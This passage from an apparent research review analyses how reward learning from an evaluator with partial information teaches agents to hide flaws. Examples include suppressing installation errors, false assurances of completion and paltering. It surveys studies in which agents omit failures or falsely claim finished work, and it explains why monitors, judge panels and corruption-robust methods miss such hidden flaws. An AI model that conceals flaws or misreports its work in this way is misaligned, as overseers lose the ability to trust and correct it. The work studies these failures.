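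The bookkeeping also works for random observations, but the earlier step, where naive training ends up maximising J_obs, relies on observations being deterministic. If the evaluator spots a flaw only some of the time, her choices average over several noisy comparisons, and inverting the formula no longer recovers G_obs exactly. For a random spot check, including the result in the state can avoid this problem.

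The proof assumes so little about the evaluator that the theorem holds however careful or careless she is. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't predict which failure will occur or how much value will be lost. Overestimation alone is also not a reliable sign of trouble. Lang and colleagues construct cases where training settles on the best action even though the evaluator overrates it, and others where it settles on a poor action that she underrates.

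An agent can learn to hide bad news that it did not cause. In one of their abstract examples, a run starts in a bad state by chance. The agent could collect some extra reward along the way, but doing so would reveal the bad start. If the start was bad enough, naive training teaches the agent to give up that reward and take a route that could be mistaken for a luckier run. The flaws in the running example also arise by chance, but the agent can hide one without giving anything up.

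### The hidden installation error

In the software-installation example, the agent first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards) with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5 if errors were logged normally. If they were suppressed, failure subtracts 5 + r, where r measures how much the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

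The evaluator reads only the log. If the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, she assigns probability p_hide to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − p_hide to it never having tried.

| What happened | True return | What the log shows | Perceived return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the drivers | 1 | Drivers only | 1 − p_hide(5 + r) |
| CUDA failed, error suppressed | −4 − r | Drivers only | 1 − p_hide(5 + r) |
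| CUDA failed, error logged | −4 | Drivers and an error | −4 |
| CUDA installed, with or without suppression | 11 | Drivers and CUDA | 11 |

Suppression changes her score only when the installation fails. It then pays if 1 − p_hide(5 + r) is above −4, which means

p_hide < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6. An evaluator who is 80% sure she is looking at a hidden failure still gives it −3.8, slightly better than the −4 for an honest failure.

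Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, p_hide is 0.5 and r is 1. Logging errors then gives a true average of 3.5, and suppressing them gives 3. The evaluator perceives 3.5 for logging and 4.5 for suppressing. Naive training therefore teaches the agent to suppress errors, with an average overestimation error of 1.5.

Her suspicion has to be much stronger here than in the running example, where u = 0.5 was enough. Both thresholds come from the same fraction,

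(I − D) / (I − H),

where I is the value of the innocent explanation, D the value of the disclosed problem and H the value of the hidden one. In the running example this is (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. If disclosure leads to a cheap repair, D is close to I and a little suspicion is enough to make honesty pay. If disclosure only puts a failure on the record, D is close to H, and she has to be nearly certain.

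(The two agents also decide at different times. The silent agent knows about its flaw when it writes the report, while the installing agent has to choose suppression before it knows whether anything will fail.)

Training can also go wrong when the evaluator strongly suspects hidden errors and CUDA is unlikely to install. If the chance of success is below one third, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. Naive training never produces this policy, whatever the value of p_hide, as long as success is possible. An attempt with errors suppressed looks the same as stopping if it fails and visibly succeeds otherwise, so on average it looks better than stopping to the evaluator. If p_hide is above the threshold, the agent instead attempts the installation with errors visible to prove that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification. For instance, with a 10% chance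 of success, p_hide = 0.9 and r = 1, stopping is worth 1 but looks like −4.4 to the evaluator, so the agent chooses the visible attempt, which is worth −2.5 and looks like −2.5.

### The verbose log

Lang and colleagues' other example reverses the meaning of an empty log. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a numerical library. NumPy's default logging prints only errors, so a successful installation is silent. A verbose option prints a long confirmation that the evaluator would rather not read. Success is worth 5, or 5 − r with the verbose log, and failure is worth −1. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the evaluator assigns probability p_default to a silent installation and the remaining probability to the agent having skipped it.

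The best policy is to install NumPy with default logging, provided the chance of success is high enough. Naive training never produces this policy unless success is certain. Skipping NumPy always produces a log that the human evaluator values at 5 × p_default. A default installation produces the same log if it succeeds and a visible error if it fails, so any chance of failure makes it look worse on average.

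This leaves skipping and verbose logging. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, the verbose installation's apparent and true values are both 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Skipping looks better than that if p_default is above 0.3, so a trusting evaluator trains the agent to skip the installation. If she is more suspicious, the agent learns to do the installation but gives her excessive output. The default installation would have been worth 2.

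The evaluator cannot, in general, avoid such results by scoring more cleverly. Suppose actions b and c lead to outcomes that look the same to her, and c is the best action but occasionally produces the outcome of action a, which looks different. No score reliably trains the agent to choose c, because she must give the same score to b's outcome and c's usual outcome. If that score is higher than her score for a, the agent learns to choose b, which never produces a's outcome. If it is lower, the agent learns to choose a.

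### Training that allows for what she can't see

Part of the fault lies with the learning algorithm, which wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If someone knew her beliefs, one could build B into the algorithm and ask which true returns would explain her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings with r = 1:

| Setting | Naive training | Training that models her beliefs | Truly best |
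|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, p_hide = 0.5 | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, p_hide = 0.9 | Tries openly | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% success, p_default = 0.9 | Skips NumPy | Default installation | Default installation |
| NumPy, 50% success, p_default = 0.1 | Verbose installation | Default installation | Default installation |

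Naive training was right in none of the four settings, and the improved version was right in three. Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck. The evaluator was a formula, and the algorithm received its exact choice probabilities, so these results test the theory in a very small world. Across a wider range of values for r and the two beliefs, naive training switched behaviour where the formulas predicted, except in four NumPy cases.

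The remaining failure comes from what Lang and colleagues call *ambiguity*. Two return functions produce exactly the same feedback if the difference between them disappears when B averages over the runs she can't tell apart. More comparisons can't separate them. Formally, the ambiguity is

ker B ∩ im Γ,

where ker B contains the differences that B averages to zero, and im Γ contains those that can arise by adding up rewards for individual states.

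A successful CUDA installation looks the same to her with or without suppression, so her feedback determines only the average value of the two, weighted by her beliefs. If she thinks them equally likely, values of 10 for each fit her choices as well as 0 for normal logging and 20 for suppression. An algorithm that infers the second pair will suppress errors, even though it has modelled her beliefs perfectly. The NumPy example avoids this ambiguity because the states in a run that skips NumPy also appear in other runs, and feedback on those runs determines the value of skipping. The algorithm can then calculate the value of the quiet installation from the average.

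The running example is ambiguous too. From her score of 0.92 at u = 0.1, an algorithm that knows u can infer only that 0.9x + 0.1z = 0.92, where x is the value of a flawless program and z the value of one with a hidden flaw. The true values, x = 1 and z = 0.2, satisfy this equation, but so do x = 0.9 and z = 1.1, which would make it right to hide the flaw. A second evaluator with the same x and z but u = 0.3 would give a score of 0.76. That gives a second equation, so the algorithm could solve for x and z, provided it knows both evaluators' beliefs exactly.

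Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs B leads to only a small error in the inferred returns. When there is ambiguity, modelling her beliefs can make the results worse. In one of their examples, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than naive training does. It's also unclear how to obtain B in practice, since people don't hold beliefs about every detail of a complex environment.

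### Adding the agent's own report

Lang and colleagues leave self-reports out of their analysis, but Theorem 4.5 covers them if the report is treated as part of the state. Each state is a pair (w, m), where w is the condition of the work and m is the report. The agent's action is to write m, and the evaluator sees m and whatever part of w is visible to her. Any randomness in how the agent writes belongs to its policy, so a given state always looks the same to her.

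The three columns of the running example's matrix already have this form, since each combines a condition of the program with what the agent reported. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* does something similar in practice. It treats a final report as deceptive if the report suggests more success than the full record of the run supports. Success is scored as 0 or 1, so a deceptive report has an overestimation error of 1.

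Including reports in the state also lets us compare silence with a false assurance. Suppose the agent can also state that it checked the program and found no flaws. If the evaluator then puts the probability of a hidden flaw at only 0.02, she gives the program a score of 1 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.984, compared with 0.92 for silence and 0.6 for disclosure. So if she trusts an assurance more than silence, the training that teaches the agent to say nothing will go on to teach it to give false assurances instead.

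Valuing a false assurance less than silence would not help much, because she so rarely suspects one. Silence would score higher again only if a program with a false assurance were worth 3.2 less than one whose flaw went unmentioned, which is four times the gap between the best and worst programs in the example.

### Experiments that changed the feedback

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an early test with language models, used an imperfect reward to train models to answer questions and write programs. The models learned to persuade evaluators even when they were wrong. For comparison, the paper also used a perfect reward, which the model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness then rose, but human approval barely rose or even fell. On the questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the model hadn't been trained to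 explain itself convincingly. The comparison is good evidence that the imperfect reward made the models persuasive even when wrong, though arguing well for a wrong answer is different from leaving out a known flaw.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of training that differ only in what the evaluator knows. A chatbot advises a shopper choosing among three products, and only the chatbot can see a table of their features. In one version, the evaluator rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In the other, the evaluator first learns how the purchase would turn out, for instance whether the product has the 8K screen the shopper asked for. A larger language model plays the evaluator and simulates the outcomes.

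With immediate ratings, satisfaction kept rising during training while the real benefit to the shopper fell below zero. With ratings given in hindsight, both rose. Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
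| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people could hardly tell the chatbots apart. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the two had about the same J_obs but very different J. This is probably the most direct evidence that a language model learns to mislead when its evaluator lacks information. Liang and colleagues describe both inventing or exaggerating good features and omitting or playing down bad ones, but their measures combine the two, so the results don't show how much of the misleading was silence. In the conversation they print, the chatbot falsely claims that two products have 8K screens.

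*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to separating them. It counts several kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF, including unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, usually by leaving something out. On a marketplace benchmark, paltering rose by 57.8% after RLHF and unverified claims rose by 55.6%. On a benchmark of political questions, the increases were only about 4%. The comparison shows that the training increased paltering, but not that the evaluator's missing information was the reason. Testing that would require repeating the training with a better-informed evaluator, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

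### What current agents leave out

Among studies of finished models, the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues separates omissions from false claims most clearly. By their counts, the three GPT-5.6 models together failed to mention the gap in 45% of their incomplete reviews and falsely claimed a complete review in 48%. Claude Fable 5 failed to mention the gap in only one of its 53 incomplete reviews, but falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of them. Fable 5 would therefore look almost perfectly honest in a study that measured only omissions, and measuring only false claims would miss about half of the problem in the GPT models.

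Figures from laboratories are harder to interpret. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the consultancy Digital Applied's guide to Anthropic's system card for those models, the card reports dishonest summaries of coding work at a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. That rate doesn't separate omissions from false statements. It is also far below what Smyth and colleagues found for Fable 5 on incomplete reviews, so a good result on one kind of report may not carry over to another.

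Dividing up the work did not make the reports more honest either. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to hand parts of the review to subagents or prohibited them from doing so. Requiring delegation led agents to cover more files. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

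*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. When agents couldn't open the file they needed, they answered without reporting the failure in 27.5% (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi-K2) of cases. Many of these agents guessed or made up an answer, so the rates don't measure omission alone. Another test came closer to doing so. The requested file was unreadable, but a file with a similar name was available, and GLM-4.5 used that file without saying so 90% of the time. Strict answer formats, such as multiple choice, made concealment more common, perhaps because they leave little room for a caveat.

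Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, focused on false claims and invented details. They showed six models a tool call that had already failed and collected 3,600 responses under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that hadn't happened. Telling the models to be open about failures lowered this to 9.3%. In the first three models they tested, the false claims came mostly from prompts that demanded a definite choice or asked the model to conceal the failure, and neutral prompts produced almost none.

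Smyth and colleagues also used neutral prompts, and false claims were common in their study. This may be because the agents reviewing files had cut corners themselves over a long job, whereas Zhu and colleagues showed the model a single, obvious failure just before it answered.

*DecepEval* (2026) includes a condition in which the instructions warn agents that honestly reporting unfinished work will bring an immediate evaluation penalty. Under this kind of pressure, agents invented results less often than they withheld part of what they knew, overstated what they had done, or relied on something they knew to be out of date. One agent cited an authorisation without mentioning that it had been withdrawn. Because the incentive comes from the prompt, these tests show that models can respond to a penalty for disclosure, but not that training had already taught them to expect one.

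### Was the training to blame?

These studies measured finished models without changing their training, so they can't show why the models leave things out. The best evidence from a developer is OpenAI's explanation, relayed by Smyth and colleagues, which attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 94% of incomplete reviews.

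Smyth and colleagues also cite *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, even where this favours finishing the task over honesty. That would fit Lang and colleagues' account, since an agent trained to maximise J_obs does better if it knows what the evaluator will think.

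A rival explanation is that the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, so no evaluator was ever fooled. Claiming to be finished and being finished would then have earned the same reward, and a model could have learned to pursue either. The difference would appear only later, on jobs long enough to make cutting corners attractive. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and Smyth and colleagues consider it as plausible an explanation of their results as rewards from misinformed graders.

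On this account, a better-informed grader would have given the same scores on those easy tasks. Her extra information could matter only if the training included harder tasks, where agents sometimes fall short. A grader who saw only the final report would then be in the same position as the evaluator in the running example, and agents would start to score higher by staying silent about flaws.

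## Can the remedies for corrupt rewards uncover a hidden flaw?

Most remedies for corrupt rewards cannot uncover a hidden flaw. They work when errors are rare, when a wrong score differs clearly from neighbouring scores, or when a reading taken elsewhere would contradict it. None of these conditions holds when the evaluator scores a silently flawed program. The one remedy that helps requires some states where the reward is known to be right, so someone has to inspect the program with full evidence.

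### The mirror image

Everitt and colleagues (2017) measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for its environment. Their *no-free-lunch theorem* applies when an agent knows nothing about how its rewards might be corrupted, so any true reward function could be paired with any corruption function. In that case, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

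The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

The two changes cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. In the running example at u = 0.1, the pair looks like this:

| State | True reward | True reward in the mirror image | Observed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Flawed and disclosed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
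| Flawed and unmentioned | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.92 |

Disclosing a program's flaw is the best choice in the real world, but it loses 0.4 in the mirror image, where hidden flaws are valuable. Silence loses 0.4 in the real world and nothing in the mirror image. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them loses 0.2 on average in each world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

The rewards alone can't rule out the strange possibility that someone ordering software wants it to have hidden flaws. To rule it out, designers have to assume something about the corruption function.

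A mild assumption about errors in the reward is not enough to reveal them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies language models trained on the verdicts of an automatic verifier, such as a set of tests for a program. The verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. This rules out a complete mirror image, because every answer the verifier rejects is wrong. But the training record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong, because the prompts, answers and verdicts would be the same whichever ones were wrong, and even if none were. A monitor that reads only this record therefore raises the alarm just as often when there are no accepted errors as when there are some.

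Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment to training based on this record is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer too. If the errors and the correct answers were swapped, the record would look the same, so an adjustment that suppressed the errors in the original case would suppress the correct answers in the swapped one.

These are limits on what one can guarantee without further information. A monitor that understands programming might well find a bug in code that passed its tests, but it would be using knowledge the verifier didn't supply.

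### When only a few states are corrupt

The positive results in the 2017 paper depend on an assumption called *limited reward corruption*. Under this assumption, the designers may have ensured that the observed reward is correct in some "safe" states, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming instead that the error is small everywhere, but their own examples violate that assumption, as does the hidden flaw, which has an error of 0.72.

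An ordinary agent can do badly even when corruption is limited. Theorem 16 concerns two idealised agents that start with a prior belief about which world they are in. The *RL agent* maximises observed reward. The *CR agent* maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about it. In some environments, both agents suffer nearly the largest possible regret, even with only two corrupt states.

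Suppose a CR agent can move to any of 100 risky states, with possible rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. After looking at every state, it settles on a favourite. Now consider another world with the same observed rewards, in which the favourite is really worth 0.01 and the state with the lowest observed reward is really worth 1. Only those two states need to be corrupt. Because the agent sees the same rewards, it picks the same favourite and gets 0.99 less than it could at every step. The argument works for almost any prior, because the only requirement is that the agent settles on a favourite.

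With hidden flaws, the behavior of an agent that treats its scores as evidence depends heavily on its prior beliefs. If it believes the evaluator is probably right, it takes the 0.92 to mean that she likes programs with hidden flaws. If it starts out sure that people dislike hidden flaws, it discloses them whatever the scores are. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want from software, so its prior may well be good. But ordinary training doesn't produce a CR agent. Everitt and colleagues note that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action leads to, converges to the RL agent in simple settings.

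### Reading a state's reward from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while in that state. If the shower short-circuits the robot's reward sensor, every reading the robot gets about the shower comes from the broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled reinforcement learning* as a remedy, in which the agent can also learn about a state while in a different one. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

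Formally, an agent in state s receives a pair

⟨s′, R̂_s(s′)⟩,

where s′ is a randomly chosen state and R̂_s(s′) is its reward as read from s. A blank, written #, means that the reward of s′ can't be read from there. A state s now counts as corrupt if any reading taken in it is wrong.

The paper's smallest example has two states, s₁ and s₂, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the rewards of s₁ and s₂.

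| | Read from s₁ | Read from s₂ | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, both states give the same readings. The agent knows that at least one of the states isn't corrupt, so those readings must be right. The ordinary agent has only one reading of each state and can't tell whether one of them is false.

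Theorem 19 generalises this. If the agent can always get from any state to any other, and each state's reward can be read either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time. At most q of the more than 2q readings are wrong, so the correct ones form a majority. The CR agent's average regret then falls to zero in the long run.

The paper lists several existing methods that could supply such readings. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully. An agent can also learn values from stories, since it can hear a story about almost any state from almost any other state.

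### Why the readings agree

Voting works for a faulty sensor because the fault affects reports from only one place. If reports from the kitchen and the hall put the shower's reward at 0, and the report from the shower itself puts it at 1, the majority is right. But an evaluator who can't see a flaw in the program gives it 0.92 wherever the agent is, so voting can't reveal the flaw.

In the two-state example, let s₁ be a flawed program with the flaw disclosed and s₂ the same program with the flaw unmentioned. From both states, the agent reads a reward of 0.6 for s₁ and 0.92 for s₂. If it believes that at most one state is corrupt, it concludes with certainty that the true reward of s₂ is 0.92. An ordinary agent, with only a single reading of s₂, would have to allow that the reading might be wrong.

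The theorem's conditions don't hold here, so this case doesn't contradict it. The agent gets a wrong answer in every state from which it can ask about the hidden flaw, so all of these states count as corrupt. There are at most q of them, but the theorem requires more than 2q.

Taking more readings doesn't help either. In newer work on Q-learning, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary change a portion of the reward data arbitrarily, and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) assumes each observation has a fixed chance of being corrupt. If most readings of a state are clean, a robust statistic such as the median can be close to the true reward. But every reading of the silently flawed program is corrupt, so the median is still 0.92.

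Knowing where feedback is unreliable helps only if the answers there still carry some information. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) compares two worlds that differ only in certain hard cases, where each answer favours the better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. If an oracle flags the hard cases, a learner can direct its questions there, and the number it needs to distinguish the two worlds grows as 1/ε². A hidden flaw corresponds to ε = 0, because the evaluator gives the same answer whether or not the flaw is there, so no number of questions is enough. It therefore doesn't help to know that the reports to worry about are the ones that mention no flaw.

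### More evaluators

Perhaps other evaluators would have other blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how far this holds for language models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item in 1,000, but this happened on 51 in 1,000.

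Kohli converts the average correlation φ between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

These judges had all the relevant text in front of them, and a panel does worse when evidence is missing. If no judge can see a flaw, they all miss it, so φ is 1 and the formula gives one vote however many judges there are. A panel would help only if some of its members could find flaws that the others couldn't.

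Agreement within a panel of judges doesn't show that the panel is right, either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Raising the assumed quality of an answer and lowering every judge's assumed error by the same amount always leaves the scores unchanged.

In the running example, suppose every judge on a panel has u = 0.3 and the agent hides all its flaws. The judges then all give every program 0.76. In fact 70% of the programs are worth 1 and 30% are worth 0.2, but the scores would fit equally well if every program were worth 0.76 and no judge were mistaken. Afrin and Shihab conclude that one needs either further assumptions or an outside measure of quality. They add that any noise in the outside measure looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

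### What a safe state contributes

Theorem 19's other condition is more promising, because a single reading from a safe state is enough. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent might be safe from corruption when it is back in the lab. A working sensor in the lab is enough for a robot with a faulty one, but a hidden flaw requires someone who can find it, by running more tests or reading the code closely. An evaluator who only reads the same report in the lab still gives 0.92. Once she has found the flaw she gives 0.2, and she would do the same anywhere else, so the evidence corrects her score and decoupling adds nothing to its accuracy.

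Decoupling can let an agent learn more from that evidence, though. In the theorem, one trustworthy reading is enough to establish a state's true reward. The running example treats all silently flawed programs as the same state, so a CR agent could learn from a single inspection that their true reward is 0.2, and it would disclose its flaws from then on. With real software, the agent would have to generalise from the inspected flaw to quite different ones. An agent that maximises observed reward wouldn't apply the lesson, because its uninspected programs would still be rated 0.92.

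Moya and colleagues build inspections into training. They audit some accepted answers to find out which are correct, and use the results to correct the updates that the verifier's rewards produce. If the correction outweighs the verifier's tendency to reinforce errors, accepted errors become rarer and correct answers more common. They found both effects in small simulated problems and in a language model.

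It matters which programs people inspect, because inspecting one with a disclosed flaw confirms the evaluator's 0.6 and reveals nothing about her blind spot. The problem is easier in the game in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, where a scorekeeper's reports suddenly reverse and a language model has to decide whether the payouts changed or the scorekeeper began to lie. One verified result is enough to decide, because in this game a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. The evaluator in the running example is accurate about some programs and wrong about others, so no single check can clear her.

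The models' answers also suggest that an agent may make poor use of good evidence. Qwen2.5-72B recognised every lying scorekeeper but also called an honest one a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed. Even when it had correctly identified a liar, it followed the liar's reports more than 80% of the time when asked separately which option to choose. These are older models that had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so current agents might do considerably better.

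### Choosing at random among the good scores

Everitt and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no extra data, and they expect it to remain usable when the errors come from misevaluation. A *quantilising* agent picks a state at random from all those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ and stays there, rather than going to the state with the highest observed reward. If most of the states above the threshold are sound, it will probably pick a sound one.

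At worst, q of the states above the threshold are corrupt and worth nothing, while the others are worth at least δ. The theorem also assumes that high rewards are common, so that at least a share 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold. If |S| is the number of states, the agent's average true reward is then at least

δ(1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits the average regret to

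1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. In the running example two of the three states are corrupt, and the bound is about 0.97. That is no guarantee at all, since even the worst state is worth 0.2 and no behaviour could have a regret above 0.8. (Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply, because rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 narrowly fail the assumption that high rewards are common.)

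The corrupt share would be high even with many more states. Suppose a program could have any one of many flaws, each of which the agent could disclose or hide. There would be as many hidden-flaw states as disclosed-flaw states, so the corrupt share would approach one half, and the bound would still be about 0.91.

If a quantilising agent has a flawed program and the threshold is 0.6 or lower, both disclosure and silence qualify, and the agent discloses half of its flaws. The average value of a flawed program is then 0.4, compared with 0.2 if the agent always hides flaws and 0.6 if it always discloses them. The agent improves on always hiding flaws, but it does so by ignoring the difference between the scores. If the threshold is above 0.6, only silence qualifies.

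In the 2017 experiments, too, quantilising agents did better when there were more good options. The agents moved around a grid with one corrupt tile, which appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing, and one or more good tiles worth 0.9. With four good tiles, the best quantilising agent averaged 0.77 in true reward, while Q-learning got 0.01. With one good tile, the best quantilising agent averaged 0.38.

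Quantilisation suits corruption that is hard to reach, such as hijacking a reward channel, which may take a long and unusual sequence of actions. But staying silent about a flaw takes no effort, and every flaw is an opportunity to do so.

### Looking for scores that stand out

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, try to find the corrupt states from the rewards themselves. They assume that true reward changes smoothly, so that similar states have similar rewards. Given a distance d(x, y) between states, the true rewards must satisfy

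|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Corrupt states must break this rule by more than sound states do. An algorithm ranks the states by how much their observed rewards violate the rule, and removes those with the largest violations until no violations remain. Mancuso and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states if the assumptions hold.

In the test grids, a few squares displayed a reward of 11 when the true reward was 6. An agent trained on the displayed rewards went to one of those squares and averaged a true return of 48. With the detection algorithm, the agent reached 64, as good as an agent trained on the true rewards, but needed about twice as much data.

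A hidden flaw produces no spike, because the silently flawed program scores the same as a flawless one. For the true rewards to obey the smoothness rule, those two states must be at least 0.8 apart, and each must be at least 0.4 from the disclosed state. Their observed rewards are equal, and each differs from the disclosed state's by 0.32, so the algorithm finds no violation and flags nothing as corrupt. Changing the evaluator's level of suspicion doesn't alter this result, because her scores for reported and unreported flaws never differ by more than 0.4.

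These distances are arguably too large, since a flawed program can differ from a sound one by a single character. But with smaller distances, the true reward would jump between similar programs while the evaluator's scores stayed smooth, which is the reverse of what the method assumes. If all three states were 0.1 apart, only the 0.6 for the disclosed flaw would stand out. The algorithm would mark that state as corrupt and accept the other two, although the evaluator scored only the disclosed flaw correctly.

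## Does decoupled approval remove the incentive to hide flaws?

Decoupled approval does not remove the incentive to hide flaws. It stops an agent from gaining by altering the evaluator's score, provided the alteration raises every score by the same amount. But if the evaluator doesn't know about a flaw, her own opinion of a report that omits it is already too high, and the method trains the agent on that opinion. Decoupled approval helps with hidden flaws only when something the agent does, or asks her about, happens to bring the flaw to her attention.

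### How the algorithm works

Uesato and colleagues explain their idea through a version that is impractical because a person has to respond before every step. The agent describes in words what it proposes to do, and a person scores the proposal before the agent acts. Because the score is already given, an action that tampers with scores can't affect its own score.

Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait. At each step the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the evaluator scores the other, called the query action. The agent asks about the state it is in, whereas in the decoupled feedback of 2017 it learned about a random state. The evaluator's effort therefore goes into situations the agent actually meets.

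The policy-gradient version, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly, runs as follows:

1. Set θ to 0, which in a standard setup makes every action equally likely.
2. Observe the current state s.
3. Draw an action a and, independently, a query action k, both from the current policy π.
4. Carry out a, which leads to a new state s′.
5. Receive the score d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)). Here δ(s, k) is the evaluator's approval of k, and c is the corruption function from the CFMDP.
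6. Change the parameters to θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s), and go back to step 2.

Moving θ in the direction ∇ log π(k | s) makes the query action k more likely, and α is a small step size. A higher score pushes the update more strongly towards k. The agent ignores all later scores because approval already reflects long-term consequences. If k always equalled a, this would be ordinary training on approval.

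### Why tampering stops paying

The proof assumes that tampering adds a number to the score, and that this number may depend on the state but not on the query:

c(s′, k, d) = d + b(s′).

A button that adds 5 points to whatever score comes next fits this description. Some such assumption is necessary. For example, if tampering replaced every score with the same constant, the agent could learn nothing from the scores.

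Leaving out α, the average update is then

E[(δ(s, k) + b(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)]
= E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into a product because s′ depends on the action taken, and the agent drew k independently of that action. The second factor in the product is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is exactly the average update that untouched approval would produce. This is Proposition 7 in the paper by Uesato and colleagues.

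In ordinary training, the action that presses the button is also the action under review, so the extra points always reinforce pressing it. With decoupling, the 5 points still enter the update whenever the agent presses the button, but they strengthen whichever action the evaluator happens to be scoring, so over many steps they act as noise.

The proof removes b and leaves δ unchanged, so decoupling cancels errors that tampering adds to the evaluator's approval, but not errors in the approval itself. In the running example with u = 0.1, the evaluator's actual approval of a silently flawed program is 0.92, so the whole error of 0.72 goes into training.

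If δ stands instead for her fully informed approval, which the CFMDP also allows, her ignorance counts as corruption. This corruption affects only queries about silence, since queries about disclosure get the right score. The offset therefore depends on the query, so the proof no longer applies and the guarantee is lost. The guarantee does hold under the other definition, but there it applies to a mistaken score.

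Uesato and colleagues also give a version for Q-learning, which learns a value for each action. They prove that, in a small world where the agent can store a separate value for every state and action, the difference between the learned values of two actions converges to the difference between their approvals. Silence gets 0.32 more approval than disclosure, so the proof that this agent won't learn to tamper also implies that it will learn to hide the flaw.

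The Q-learning version needs a correction because the query and the action are independent only given the current policy, and the policy changes during training. In periods when the agent often tampers, it also often asks about tampering, so those queries tend to coincide with inflated scores. The correction gives larger updates to queries that the agent rarely asks. Uesato and colleagues tested this in a tiny world with one good action and one that adds 10 to the feedback. Over 100 runs from random starting values, the corrected algorithm favoured the good action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and the version without decoupling did so in none.

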